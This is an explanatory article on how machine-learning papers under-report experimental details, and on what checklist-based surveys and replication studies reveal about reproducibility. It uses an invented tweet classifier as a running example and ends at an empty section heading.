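# What machine-learning papers leave out about their experiments, and whether reporting checklists help

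## What a machine-learning study must write down to be repeated

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Most research in the field is experimental. A team proposes a method, runs it on data and publishes a score for how well it does, and other teams build on that score or try to beat it. To check the score, they need to know what the first team did, but authors often leave much of that out. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, surveyed 400 conference papers to measure how much. Most of the large conferences now have authors fill in a reporting checklist when they submit a paper, marking each item as reported, not reported or not applicable.

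How much authors need to write down depends on what another team wants to do with the study.

### An invented text classifier

Suppose a team trains a small neural network, M, to label tweets as positive or negative. They train it on a dataset, D, of tweets that people have already labelled, and write in their paper, "We trained model M on dataset D and reached 91.3% accuracy." Accuracy is the share of tweets that the model labels correctly.

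A reported score is the result of a pipeline of steps: collecting, cleaning and splitting the data, building features, and tuning, training and evaluating the model. Researchers make choices at every step, sometimes without noticing. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2022), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, searched the literature for choices that can lead an experiment to a false conclusion and counted 41. Building even a small classifier involves many of these choices.

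A study should first record how its data were collected and cleaned. Suppose D exists in two versions, because its owners withdrew some tweets after the first release. The team used the older version and removed the neutral tweets, since M can assign only two labels. A reader can't learn either fact from the team's one sentence. Real studies make similar cuts. In *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis*, Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2026) took three public sets of tweets, removed the neutral ones, merged the various emotions into positive and negative, and kept a sample of about 35%. They report all of this, but a team that knew only the names of the datasets would start from different tweets.

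Next the team splits the tweets into a training set, from which the model learns; a validation set, on which the team compares settings; and a test set, which supplies the final score. "We split the data at random, 80/10/10" would be a normal way to report this, but it doesn't identify the test tweets. Gundersen and Kjensmo ask for both the procedure and a record of which samples went where. The procedure also matters because a bad split can cause leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model or its tuning and inflates the score. For example, if copies of one tweet land in both the training set and the test set, the model is tested on a tweet it has already seen.

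Before a neural network can process a tweet, the team must turn it into features, the quantities that the model takes as input. They have to cut the text into units (tokenisation), and they may also put it in lower case, reduce words to their stems or drop common words such as "the". Magsarjav and colleagues tested 5,120 combinations of such steps in 15 different orders, with four simple classifiers. For the best of the four, the choice of tokeniser had the largest effect on all three datasets, as measured by the F-statistic, which compares the variation that a choice explains with the unexplained variation. The order of the steps mattered far less, and average scores for the best and worst orders were within half a percentage point of each other. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field, cites work in which a wrong preprocessing choice could cut accuracy by more than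 25% with the same model and dataset. A team can hardly know in advance which choices will affect its results, so it has good reason to record even those that seem minor.

The study must also record how the team tuned its hyperparameters. A hyperparameter is a setting that the team chooses before training, such as the depth of a decision tree or, for a network like M, the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model at each step. The invented team tried a dozen learning rates by hand and kept the one with the best validation score. Another team would need to know that learning rate, the others tried, the search method and the data used to compare them. Gundersen and colleagues point out that different search methods find different best values, so a second team that replaces the hand search with an automatic one may end up with a different M. A team that can afford a thousand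 trials will also often find better settings than one that stops at twelve.

Training a network involves chance because the program sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the tweets during training. A seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, fixes those choices, so a team that records its seed has a fair chance of repeating its own run on the same machine. The same seed can give a different result on another platform. In an extreme case that Gundersen and colleagues cite, 16 identical training runs of one deep-learning model had test accuracies between 9% and 99%. If the invented team ran M five times and reported the best run, a reader who took 91.3% as M's typical score would overestimate it.

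A study should also record the software it used, including the version. The same 2022 review describes a case in which the documentation for Keras, a widely used library, gave one rule for setting the starting weights, but the code used a modified one. Results from Keras then failed to reproduce in PyTorch, another library.

That leaves the metric. Accuracy sounds self-explanatory, but it depends heavily on how many tweets of each kind the test set holds. In the smallest dataset that Magsarjav and colleagues used, 1,148 tweets are positive and 107 negative. A program that answered "positive" every time would be right on 91.5% of them, slightly better than M. They scored their classifiers with a different metric, F1:

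F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

Here TP is the number of items of the target class that the model finds, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of other items it wrongly puts in that class. A team that reports F1 must also state which class is the target. The program that always answers "positive" gets an F1 of 95.5% if the target is positive tweets and zero if it is negative ones. If the team claims that M beats a baseline, the existing method they compare it with, they should describe the baseline in the same detail. The baseline has its own pipeline, and researchers often tune it less carefully than their own method.

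*IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark focused on the gaps that stop people from implementing a research idea, distinguishes ambiguity, where a description permits several readings, from incompleteness, where a necessary step is absent. The invented sentence has both faults. "Dataset D" could mean either of two versions, and the split, the features and the tuning are missing. Ambiguity is probably the more dangerous fault, because anyone writing the code will notice that there is no split but may never find out that D had a second version.

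### Three ways to repeat the study

Gundersen and Kjensmo define reproducibility as the ability of an independent team to produce the same results with the same method, using the original team's documentation. This documentation includes text, code and data. An independent team works from it alone, so a former colleague who remembers which version of D was used does not qualify. They use "repeatability" for a lower standard, in which a team repeats its own experiment. They also distinguish the method from the program that implements it. If 91.3% depends on a quirk of the team's code or machine, the score is not due to the idea behind M.

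Other researchers distinguish "reproducible" from "replicable" but disagree about which is which. Plesser's *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (2018) traces two traditions, one that calls running the original software again "reproducing" and another that calls it "replicating". *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reserves "replicable" for work on different data. From here on, "reproducibility" has the broad sense used by Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), and a "replication" is any attempt by another team to repeat a study.

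Their definition allows three degrees, which differ in what the second team takes over from the first.

The second team can rerun the original code on the original tweets. Gundersen and Kjensmo expect a rerun to give exactly 91.3%, and if the supporting software is the same, only hardware could cause a difference. That is optimistic for a model like M, because without a fixed seed, even two runs on the same machine will differ. A rerun may also cover only part of the pipeline. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, note that some authors release a trained model and the code to test it but not the training code, so outsiders can repeat the evaluation but none of the earlier steps.

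Or the second team can write its own code for M from the paper's description and run it on the original tweets. This is a reimplementation. The score should be the same or close, and if it is, the first team's code was not the cause of the result.

The most demanding way to repeat the study is to write new code and gather new tweets. Gundersen and Kjensmo call this the most general degree of reproducibility. The new results need not match the original 91.3%, but they should support the same hypothesis, for instance that M beats the baseline. Gundersen and Kjensmo want this judged by a statistical test, with a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new discoveries. We learn the most about M from a success of this kind, because neither the original code nor the original data can explain it.

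Reimplementing a study on new data requires the least documentation. For a rerun, the original team must share the method, the data and the complete experiment, including code and settings. For a reimplementation on the same data, they can leave out the code. For a reimplementation on new data, a description of the method is enough. The second team has to write, collect or guess whatever the original team does not share.

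Anyone repeating a study has to guess the details its paper leaves out. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, gives the example of researchers who tried to rebuild the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero and found several details missing from the first paper. AI agents that repeat studies have the same problem. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents recovered a large share of published social-science results from the text and data alone. It traces many of their errors to details that the papers left vague or omitted, which the agents had to infer. In *RECLAIM* (2026), a test on machine-learning papers, agents succeeded considerably less often when no code was available.

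*On Reproducible AI* (Gundersen, Gil and Aha, 2018) describes a conflict of incentives between authors and outsiders. When authors share everything, outsiders trust the result more and need less effort to reproduce it. But authors save effort by sharing little, and if someone reproduces the result anyway, their method looks more general. Authors also face pressure to publish, so thin documentation is to be expected.

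Chris Drummond, a critic of the drive to archive code, argued in 2009 that a rerun is the weakest kind of check and can at most expose fraud. Pineau and colleagues partly agree, since shared code can pass on its mistakes and writing the algorithm afresh has real value. Plesser sides with Drummond on terminology but still wants the code and data preserved, because they allow others to find out why a repeat failed. Plesser's view seems better. If new code on new tweets gives 84%, the fault may lie in M, the new code, the new tweets or a step that nobody wrote down. With the original code and data, the second team can change one of these at a time.

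### Two numberings

Gundersen and Kjensmo numbered their degrees of reproducibility R1 to R3, with R1 for the rerun. In 2020 Gundersen introduced a new scheme with four types, based on what the original team shares, and numbered them in the opposite order.

| What the original team shares | What another team can do with it | 2018 label | Label since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, code and data | Rerun | R1 | R4 |
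| Text and data | Reimplementation on the same data | R2 | R3 |
| Text and code | Original code on new data | none | R2 |
| Text only | Reimplementation on new data | R3 | R1 |

The later scheme also changes the definition of reproducibility. An experiment is now reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from it, and a separate scale is used to rate how closely the repeat matched. For the tweet classifier, the closest match would be the same label on every test tweet. In a looser match, some labels differ, but M still beats the baseline when the second team compares accuracy, as in the original analysis. In the loosest match, the second team uses another metric, such as F1, and reaches the same conclusion.

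Both numberings remain in the literature, and a reader who mixes them up will get the order of generality backwards. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024), for example, associates R1 with strong generalisability, whereas in the 2018 paper R1 is the least general degree. Even the people who devised the schemes make mistakes with them. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) sort their papers by the later types, but they write "R1" where they apparently mean R4 when explaining how they looked for shared code. It is safer to say in words whether the second team had the original code and data, the data alone, or only the text.

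## Scoring a paper's documentation and what two surveys found

Surveys measure how much authors leave out by checking papers against a list of items. Gundersen and Kjensmo checked 400 conference papers by hand. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to check 56,800 in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*. Both surveys give documentation rates, meaning the share of papers that report a given item. These rates don't measure how many papers another team could replicate, though at least two later papers have interpreted the first survey's rates that way.

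### Sixteen yes-or-no items

Gundersen and Kjensmo took the 400 papers from two large, general AI conferences, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They took 100 each from IJCAI 2013, AAAI 2014, IJCAI 2016 and AAAI 2016. Seventy-five were purely theoretical, which left 325 empirical papers to score. The sampling was random except at IJCAI 2013, where 58 of the 100 papers came from an earlier survey of the conference's track on software agents, according to *Research method in AI* (Kjensmo, 2017), the master's thesis behind the survey. The 2018 paper puts the number at 50. The exception matters for the later comparison between the two years.

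The checklist has sixteen items in three groups, which Gundersen and Kjensmo call factors.

| Factor | Items |
|---|---|
| Method (5) | Problem, objective, research method, research questions, pseudocode |
| Data (4) | Training set, validation set, test set, results |
| Experiment (7) | Hypothesis, prediction, method code, experiment code, hardware, software, experiment setup |

Pseudocode is a step-by-step outline of an algorithm, written for people to read. Method code is the program that implements the new method, and experiment code is the rest of the code needed to run that program on the data and get the published scores. "Results" means the raw output, such as the label that the model M from the tweet example gave to each test tweet, and doesn't include a table of scores in the paper.

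Kjensmo describes the scoring routine, which took an estimated 10 to 12 minutes per paper. The scorer first searched the file for words such as "goal", "hypothesis" and "research question" and checked the context of each hit. For hardware, the search terms included "CPU", "GPU", "Intel" and "GB". A named processor model counted, but "a 4-core CPU" was too vague. Software counted only with a version number. If a paper mentioned cross-validation, a procedure in which different parts of the data take turns as the test set, it had to say which type. The scorer followed links to code and data but never wrote to the authors, partly to save time and partly because authors may be impossible to reach a few years later.

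### From sixteen answers to one number

Gundersen and Kjensmo turn the answers into two sets of scores. The strict scores are all or nothing:

R1 = Method ∧ Data ∧ Experiment

R2 = Method ∧ Data

R3 = Method

The symbol ∧ means "and". A factor is true only if the paper reports every item in it. The labels follow the 2018 numbering, so R1 is for a rerun, R2 for a reimplementation on the same data and R3 for a reimplementation on new data. A paper meets R1 only if it reports all sixteen items.

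The graded scores give partial credit:

R1D = (δ₁ × Method + δ₂ × Data + δ₃ × Experiment) / (δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃)

R2D = (δ₁ × Method + δ₂ × Data) / (δ₁ + δ₂)

R3D = Method

Here each factor stands for the share of its items that the paper reports, and the δs are weights. Gundersen and Kjensmo set every weight to 1, so R1D, the full-documentation score, is the average of the three shares.

Suppose the team with the tweet classifier writes a fuller paper. They state the problem they want to solve and print pseudocode, which makes two of the five method items. They share the training and test tweets, two of the four data items. They also list their hyperparameters and name their processor, which gives them two of the seven experiment items. Their full-documentation score is

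R1D = (2/5 + 2/4 + 2/7) / 3 = (0.400 + 0.500 + 0.286) / 3 = 0.395

Their R2D is 0.45 and their R3D is 0.40. They fail all three strict tests.

Suppose they have one afternoon left to improve the paper. Adding the sentence "Our research question is whether M beats the baseline" would raise the method share to 3/5 and the full-documentation score by 0.067. Cleaning up and releasing their experiment code would raise the experiment share to 3/7 and the score by only 0.048, even though the code would help another team far more than the sentence would.

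This happens because the three factors have equal weight but different numbers of items. One method item counts for 1/15 of the full score, one data item for 1/12 and one experiment item for 1/21. Counting all sixteen items equally would remove the penalty on code, but a single sentence would then count as much as a code release, which is not much better. The formulas allow other weights, and Gundersen and Kjensmo point out that single items could also be weighted. Choosing those weights well would require knowing which omissions do the most harm.

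Four of R3D's five items are statements about the purpose or design of the research, and only the fifth, pseudocode, describes how the method works. A paper that explains its method completely in prose and equations can still score zero.

### Results of the 2018 survey

The average empirical paper reported about a quarter of what the checklist asked for.

| Conference | R1D (all three factors) | R2D (method and data) | R3D (method) |
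|---|---|---|---|
| IJCAI 2013 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AAAI 2014 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| IJCAI 2016 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| AAAI 2016 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

No paper passed any of the strict tests. All three tests require every method item, including an explicit mention of the research method. Only five of the 400 papers had one, so the other 395 were bound to fail whatever else they shared. Gundersen and Kjensmo concede that the strict scores are not very informative for a survey and suggest using them as guidelines for reviewers instead.

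Kjensmo's thesis applies a more useful test to the same papers, because it covers things a second team would need to rerun the experiments. To pass, a paper had to share both kinds of code along with its training, validation and test sets, where the study had them. Only ten of the 325 papers (3.1%) passed.

Gundersen and Kjensmo also checked whether documentation was improving by comparing the 156 empirical papers from 2013 and 2014 with the 169 from 2016. The full-documentation score rose from 0.21 to 0.27, which was statistically significant. R2D rose from 0.23 to 0.27, which was not, and R3D stayed at 0.26. They conclude that authors had begun to document their experiments better, though not their methods or data.

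The evidence for this is weak. In a thesis that compares the conferences on code and data sharing item by item, Kjensmo could not confidently identify any improvement. Most of the rise in the pooled score comes from IJCAI, where R1D went from 0.20 to 0.30, while at AAAI it went from 0.21 to 0.23. The IJCAI 2013 sample contains all the agent papers, and the scorer decided that a training set did not apply to 50 of its 71 empirical papers. Kjensmo warns that an apparent rise in shared test data at IJCAI could be due to the sampling. The same could be true of the rise in the pooled score.

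The counts for individual items are more useful than the averages. Coakley and colleagues republished the counts in 2026, after re-annotating some for their own study.

| Item | Papers (of 325) | Share | Re-annotated for 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment setup | 223 | 69% | No |
| Pseudocode | 177 | 54% | No |
| Open datasets | 171 | 53% | Yes, new item |
| Dataset splits | 126 | 39% | Yes, new item |
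| Hardware | 89 | 27% | No |
| Software with versions | 46 | 14% | Yes, was 16% |
| Method code | 29 | 9% | Yes, was 26 papers |
| Experiment code | 18 | 6% | No |
| Raw results | 12 | 4% | No |

The two new items replace the original three for training, validation and test sets. The count for method code rose because a paper now only has to give a link, whereas the original survey counted a link only if the code was still there. For software, Coakley and colleagues more consistently required a name and a version number.

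The highest figure in the table, 69% for "experiment setup", is also the least reliable. Kjensmo admits that this category was meant to cover the procedure of the experiment but became, during scoring, a check on whether the paper discussed hyperparameters. Nobody checked whether the details were enough to run the experiment, so we can't tell how many of those papers gave sufficient detail.

The figures for data sharing also depend on the denominator. In Kjensmo's original data, 104 papers had open training data, which is 32% of all 325 empirical papers or 56% of the 185 for which a training set made sense. The 2018 paper reports that 49% shared data, and the 2026 re-annotation puts the figure at 53%. In a later column for AAAI's online magazine, Gundersen contrasts the 56% who shared data with the 8% who shared code, but the 56% is a share of the 185 papers and the 8% is a share of all 325.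 With all 325 as the denominator for both, the figures are 32% for data and 8% for code, so code was still shared far less often.

The conferences' rules don't seem to explain why so few papers shared method code. In 2016, 8 of 84 empirical papers shared it at IJCAI and 9 of 85 at AAAI, even though AAAI accepted supplementary material in those years and IJCAI did not. IJCAI also discouraged authors from linking to such material anonymously during review.

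### How far to trust the scores

Six of the sixteen items count only if the paper explicitly names them: the problem, the objective, the research method, the research questions, the hypothesis and the prediction. Gundersen and Kjensmo argue that this rule keeps the scoring fast and objective, since two people who search for the same word will mostly agree on whether it is there. They also think that authors should state these items explicitly so that readers have less to guess.

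The first argument is a good one, but the rule misses content that papers state in other words, and Kjensmo's thesis lets us estimate how often this happens for one item. The thesis also recorded whether papers named their "contribution". The scorer saw a contribution in almost every paper, but only 46.8% used the word in the required way, so the word search missed about half of the contributions. It probably missed many hypotheses as well, because a team that writes "we test whether M beats the baseline on D" states its hypothesis without using the word.

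This makes it risky to draw conclusions about the field from these items. Gundersen's OECD essay, *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity*, reports that only 6% of papers stated their research questions and 5% their hypotheses. It presents both figures as consistent with the view that AI is an immature science. They may be, but they may also show only that AI researchers use different vocabulary from psychologists in their papers.

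The other weakness, which Gundersen and Kjensmo acknowledge, is that nobody tried to repeat any of the 325 studies. They still conclude that documentation practices at the two conferences "render most of the reported research results irreproducible", and they cite the strict scores as proof. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the papers could have failed the strict tests on wording alone, and a second team can sometimes fill a gap in a paper by guessing sensibly or reading the code.

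Later papers have repeated the stronger claim. *Enabling Reproducibility and Meta-learning Through a Lifelong Database of Experiments (LDE)* (2022) cites the survey as finding that most of the papers are not reproducible to any degree. The survey's own first author, Gundersen, has repeated the claim too. In the introduction to their 2024 replication study, Gundersen and colleagues write that the survey indirectly estimated the reproducibility of AAAI and IJCAI research at 26%.

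The average R3D was 26%, which means that papers reported an average of between one and two of the five method items. This figure can't tell us how many of the papers another team could reproduce. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023), a review of the field's terminology, correctly notes that the survey checked whether the texts contained the items, and that nobody reimplemented a method or ran any code.

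### The 2026 survey of 56,800 papers

Scoring papers by hand, at ten minutes each, is too slow to keep up with the field. Five leading conferences published a combined 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. Coakley and colleagues, including Gundersen, therefore automated the scoring. They collected every main-conference paper from 2014 through 2024 at AAAI, IJCAI, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Of the 56,800 papers, 52,328 were empirical.

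They started from the 2018 list and cut it down. Items that hardly any paper in the old sample had reported went first, because there were too few examples to test a model on. These included hypotheses, predictions and research questions, and also experiment code and raw results. The problem and the objective went next, because the language models could not match the human labels well enough. Seven items remained:

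- open code
- open datasets
- dataset splits
- pseudocode
- hardware
- software with versions
- experiment setup

This list avoids the worst fault of the old one, since none of its seven items depends on whether a paper uses a word like "hypothesis". Unfortunately, it drops experiment code. A paper now counts as sharing code if it links to an implementation of the method, so the survey doesn't measure how often papers also shared the scripts for their experiments. In Kjensmo's data, 9 of the 26 papers that shared method code did not share those scripts.

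The team chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17 candidate models, partly for its price. They estimated that feeding it all the papers would cost about $222. For each paper, the model received the full text and a description, with examples, of what should count for each item. It had to quote a supporting passage and then answer yes or no. A link to a repository counts as open code, and so does a plain statement that the code is in the supplementary material, but a promise to release it later does not. A paper that says only that its experiments ran "on a GPU" does not get credit for reporting its hardware.

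The team refined these instructions on the 400 papers from the 2018 survey. To check the results, they then hand-labelled 160 papers drawn at random from the full set. They report the agreement as an F1 score, the same metric as in the tweet example, along with precision and recall. Readers can use these figures to work out the number of papers behind each score.

| Item | Yes, by hand (of 160) | Yes, by the model | F1 |
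|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 55 | 57 | 96.4% |
| Open datasets | 119 | 124 | 96.3% |
| Pseudocode | 70 | 79 | 94.0% |
| Open code | 74 | 81 | 92.9% |
| Experiment setup | 101 | 131 | 86.2% |
| Dataset splits | 55 | 53 | 81.5% |
| Software with versions | 14 | 18 | 81.3% |

These scores are good enough to show large trends, but the survey's rates are probably somewhat too high. The model gave more yes labels than the human labellers did for six of the seven items, including 30 more among 160 papers for experiment setup. For open code the excess is about 9%, so if it was the same in every year, a reported rate of 69% would really be about 63%.

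The model also did worse on the 400 older papers, with F1 scores between 78% and 90% on the same seven items. Coakley and colleagues call the better results on the random sample surprising and suggest that the older set, from only two conferences and three years, is not typical. Another possible explanation is that older papers are harder for the model to classify, since most of the random sample comes from recent years. If so, the starting points of the trends are less certain than their end points.

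The main trends are too large for such errors to explain. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of empirical papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%, and the share with open datasets rose from 68% to 91%. The share with both rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%. The share that documented at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%. Coakley and colleagues estimate from the code and data figures that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%, but they did not test any papers. They also note that the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists.

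Only 0.1% of papers in 2014 and 1.7% in 2024 documented all seven items. As with the strict scores of 2018, one or two rarely reported items account for much of the shortfall. Only 14 of the 160 papers in the hand-labelled sample gave version numbers for their software, and that omission alone would keep more than nine papers in ten from a full score. Coakley and colleagues add that no single item is necessary for every kind of study, so a paper may have a good reason to omit one.

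### What a "yes" is worth

The tweet classifier shows how little a paper needs for a "yes". If D is a well-known public dataset, the team gets credit for open data by naming and citing it. "We split the data at random, 80/10/10" is enough for dataset splits, and the instructions to the model give an 80/10/10 split as an example of what to accept. Stating the learning rate and a few other settings is enough for the experiment setup, and a link is enough for the code. The team can get four of the seven items with four short sentences. A reader still doesn't know which version of D they used, which tweets were in the test set or how many learning rates they tried, and the link may lead to an empty page.

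Coakley and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their coding treats an incomplete repository the same as a complete and well-documented one, and the model could not open links to check their contents. A paper needs only one public dataset to get a "yes" for data. They give the example of a NeurIPS 2022 paper that used a public benchmark for most of its experiments and a private dataset for the rest. It counts as a "yes", although nobody outside the team could exactly repeat the experiments on the private data.

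The survey will also have missed some details that a careful reader could find. The model received only the text of each paper, without figures or separate supplements, and for experiment setup only the main text counted. One ICLR 2024 paper got a "no" because its settings were in an appendix, where authors under a page limit often put such details.

One of the model's errors matters for anyone using these data to study checklists. Some conferences print the authors' completed checklist in the paper itself. The model recorded the code for a NeurIPS 2022 paper as open after reading the answer "[Yes]" to the checklist question about whether the authors had included their code. The human labeller had found no code. Coakley and colleagues show this among a small selection of errors and don't say how common it is. If it is common, introducing a checklist could raise the measured rate of code sharing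 without anybody sharing more code.

The human labels are not perfect either. In an AAAI 2021 paper, the authors wrote that their source code was in the supplementary material. The model's label was yes, as its instructions required, but the human label was no, so the comparison counts this as a mistake by the model.

### Academic and industry papers

Companies have reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and earlier studies found that authors from industry shared less. The 2018 sample had only ten empirical papers written entirely by industry authors, too few to settle the question. Coakley and colleagues had far more papers and counted a paper as industry if at least one author worked for a company.

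Coakley and colleagues compared academic and industry papers on each item, at each conference, in each year, which made 378 comparisons. Academic papers had the higher documentation rate in 177 and industry papers in 200, with one tie. A difference of this size could easily be chance, and they conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic gap.

That conclusion covers two periods whose differences largely cancel out in the total. Academic papers were ahead in most comparisons from 2014 to 2017, and industry papers have been ahead in most since 2018. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies now publish less of the work they want to protect. The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and the remaining industry papers may be close to academic research in style and purpose.

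Counting wins also gives a lead of half a percentage point the same weight as a lead of twenty, and pseudocode the same weight as code. The detailed results suggest that the old complaint about code in industry papers is still partly justified. At AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS in 2024, academic papers still had the higher rate of open code, which matters more to someone who wants to rerun a study than industry papers' better descriptions of their data splits.

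### A count from evolutionary computation

Researchers in neighbouring fields have started to make similar counts. In *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation*, Da Ros, Začiragić and colleagues (2026) studied algorithms that look for good solutions by varying a set of candidates and keeping the better ones. They checked 168 papers by hand against their own checklist, all from one track of the field's main conference between 2016 and 2025. When a paper came with code, the assessor spent up to two hours trying to run it.

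Their completeness score is the share of applicable items that a paper reports, and it averaged 0.62. Papers in the 2018 survey averaged 0.24, but the two averages aren't comparable because the lists contain different items. The newer list includes some that nearly everyone reports, such as aggregated results. Far fewer authors gave the ranges over which they tuned their parameters, and random seeds were among the least reported items. The median score was 0.57 in 2020 and 0.66 in 2024, but the differences between years were not statistically significant.

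Da Ros and colleagues found an oddity in their score similar to the one in the 2018 formula. Authors who share untidy code can score lower than authors who share nothing, because sharing code adds items to the assessment, such as whether the code is documented and whether it runs. The ten papers that won a best-paper award averaged 0.60 for completeness, slightly below the 0.61 for papers without a nomination. However, 70% of the winners shared some extra material, compared with 35% of the papers without a nomination.

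They also had a language model fill in the same checklist, and measured its agreement with the human assessors by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the two agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.67, usually called substantial agreement. On the average paper, the model matched the human answer 76.8% of the time, so they disagreed on about 23% of the answers. Da Ros and colleagues put the disagreement at about 33% because they read kappa as a percentage of agreement, which it isn't. Much of the disagreement was over whether an item was missing or did not apply. People also find this hard to judge, and it changes the score because items that do not apply are left out of the calculation.

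Only 62 of the 168 papers (36.9%) came with any material beyond the paper, and for some of those it was just a PDF with more tables. The links in 11 papers no longer worked when the assessors tried them. Three papers (1.8%) provided enough for another team to attempt a full reproduction without writing to the authors.

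## Which omissions stop a replication

A documentation rate measures how often authors leave something out, but not how much harm the omission does. To learn that, someone has to try to repeat the studies. Two projects have done this by hand, one with 255 papers and the other with 22, and more recently researchers have had AI agents try it.

### 255 papers reimplemented by one person

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes his attempts to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 by writing his own code. He dropped a paper from the study if he saw the authors' code before he had succeeded. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some leeway on the numbers. For example, he accepted a claimed 700-fold speedup if he measured a 300-fold one. He reproduced 162 papers,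 or 63.5%.

Raff objects that Gundersen and Kjensmo defined reproducibility by a list of documented items without checking whether those items help anyone reproduce a paper. He tests such items directly in his own study, though he too treats their 26% figure as a share of papers.

He recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten of them were significantly related to success. One was whether the authors specified their hyperparameters. He gave full credit for this only if they stated the final values, or the selection method and the range of values they searched, so saying only that they used a grid search did not earn full credit.

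Readability had the strongest relationship with whether a paper could be reproduced. Raff defined it by how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had implemented the whole method, and he reproduced every paper that needed only one reading. This is partly circular, because he measured readability during the attempt whose outcome it was supposed to predict. But the least readable papers were also about three to six pages shorter than the others, so their authors may have cut details that he needed. Having an appendix made no significant difference.

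Papers with very detailed pseudocode did well in replication, but so did papers with none, whose authors had presumably explained the method properly in the text. The papers that did badly had a terse list of steps that sent the reader to other pages for the details. A checklist that scores pseudocode as a yes-or-no item, as both surveys did, gives these papers the same "yes" as papers with detailed pseudocode.

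Raff found no significant relationship between his success in reproducing a paper and whether its authors had stated their hardware. The amount of computing power required did matter, and he never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of machines. Whether the authors had released their code made no significant difference either. Raff deliberately avoided using released code, so this result doesn't measure its value to someone who uses it, but it suggests that authors who release code don't write noticeably clearer papers.

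Raff emailed authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who answer questions may also write better papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made him try harder. Still, the gap is so large that the answers themselves probably helped, which would mean that the papers left out details their authors knew and readers needed.

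Raff's 63.5% success rate already includes the papers whose authors replied to him. Later papers have misread this. Gundersen and colleagues, for example, say in their replication study that contacting authors raised the rate from 63.5% to 84%. Raff reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact (68%) and 23 of the 50 whose authors he did (46%), probably because he wrote to authors mostly when he was having trouble with their papers.

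Raff did not record the reason for each failure. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the authors had not written out, and missing hyperparameters or other "minor" details that turned out to matter a great deal. This is one person's experience with papers that interested him, often for a software library he was writing. Some described famous algorithms that he could look up in lecture notes. He also had plenty of time, and his longest successful attempt stretched over four and a half years. He suggests that researchers should study how long a reproduction takes instead of sorting papers into reproducible and irreproducible.

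### Twenty-two papers at 40 hours each

In a study released in 2024 and published at AAAI in 2025, Gundersen and colleagues set out to replicate 30 papers, the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, using the authors' code if it was available, and did not write to the authors.

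The replicators defined an experiment as one method run on one dataset or function, so a single paper could contain dozens. They counted a paper as a success if every experiment they completed either gave identical results or supported the original conclusion, a partial success if only some did, and a failure if none did. If they completed no experiments, they recorded no result.

| What the authors shared | Papers | Success | Partial success | Failure | No result |
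|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

With code and data, then, they reproduced six of seven papers at least partly (86%). With data alone, they reproduced five of 15 (33%).

The preprint gives five papers a worse label than the AAAI version does. It lists four as partial successes instead of successes, and a paper on classifying hyperspectral images as a failure, although none of the experiments that Gundersen and colleagues completed for it failed. Under those labels, only five of the seven papers with code would be at least partly reproduced, which contradicts the 86% in the preprint's own abstract. In the AAAI version, the results listed paper by paper add up to the totals above. Its labels also follow the stated rules and are the ones to use.

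A bigger problem is that unfinished experiments don't count against a paper. The team completed one of the ten experiments in a paper on image quality, and because that one worked, the paper counts as a success. The team completed 19 of the 55 experiments in the five successful papers with code. The standard for partial success is looser still. For a paper on an optimisation algorithm modelled on bee colonies, the team completed eight of 68 experiments and seven of those eight failed, but the paper counts towards the 33%.

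Papers with code still do better if we require at least 75% of the completed experiments to match. Five of the seven papers with code pass, compared with only one of the 15 without. But if we require matching results for at least 75% of all the experiments in the paper, only one paper in each group passes. This is largely because the 40-hour limit stopped the team from finishing 12 of the 22 papers, including some that came with code.

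The sample is also small. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.06 for the difference between six of seven (86%) and five of 15. Authors also chose whether to share their code, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Few people doubt that shared code helps, but 86% is probably too high for ordinary papers. The 22 papers were unusually famous, with a median of 1,666 citations, and the replication study cites three earlier projects that ran other researchers' shared code and repeated 25%, 26% and 32% of the studies.

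### The twenty problems

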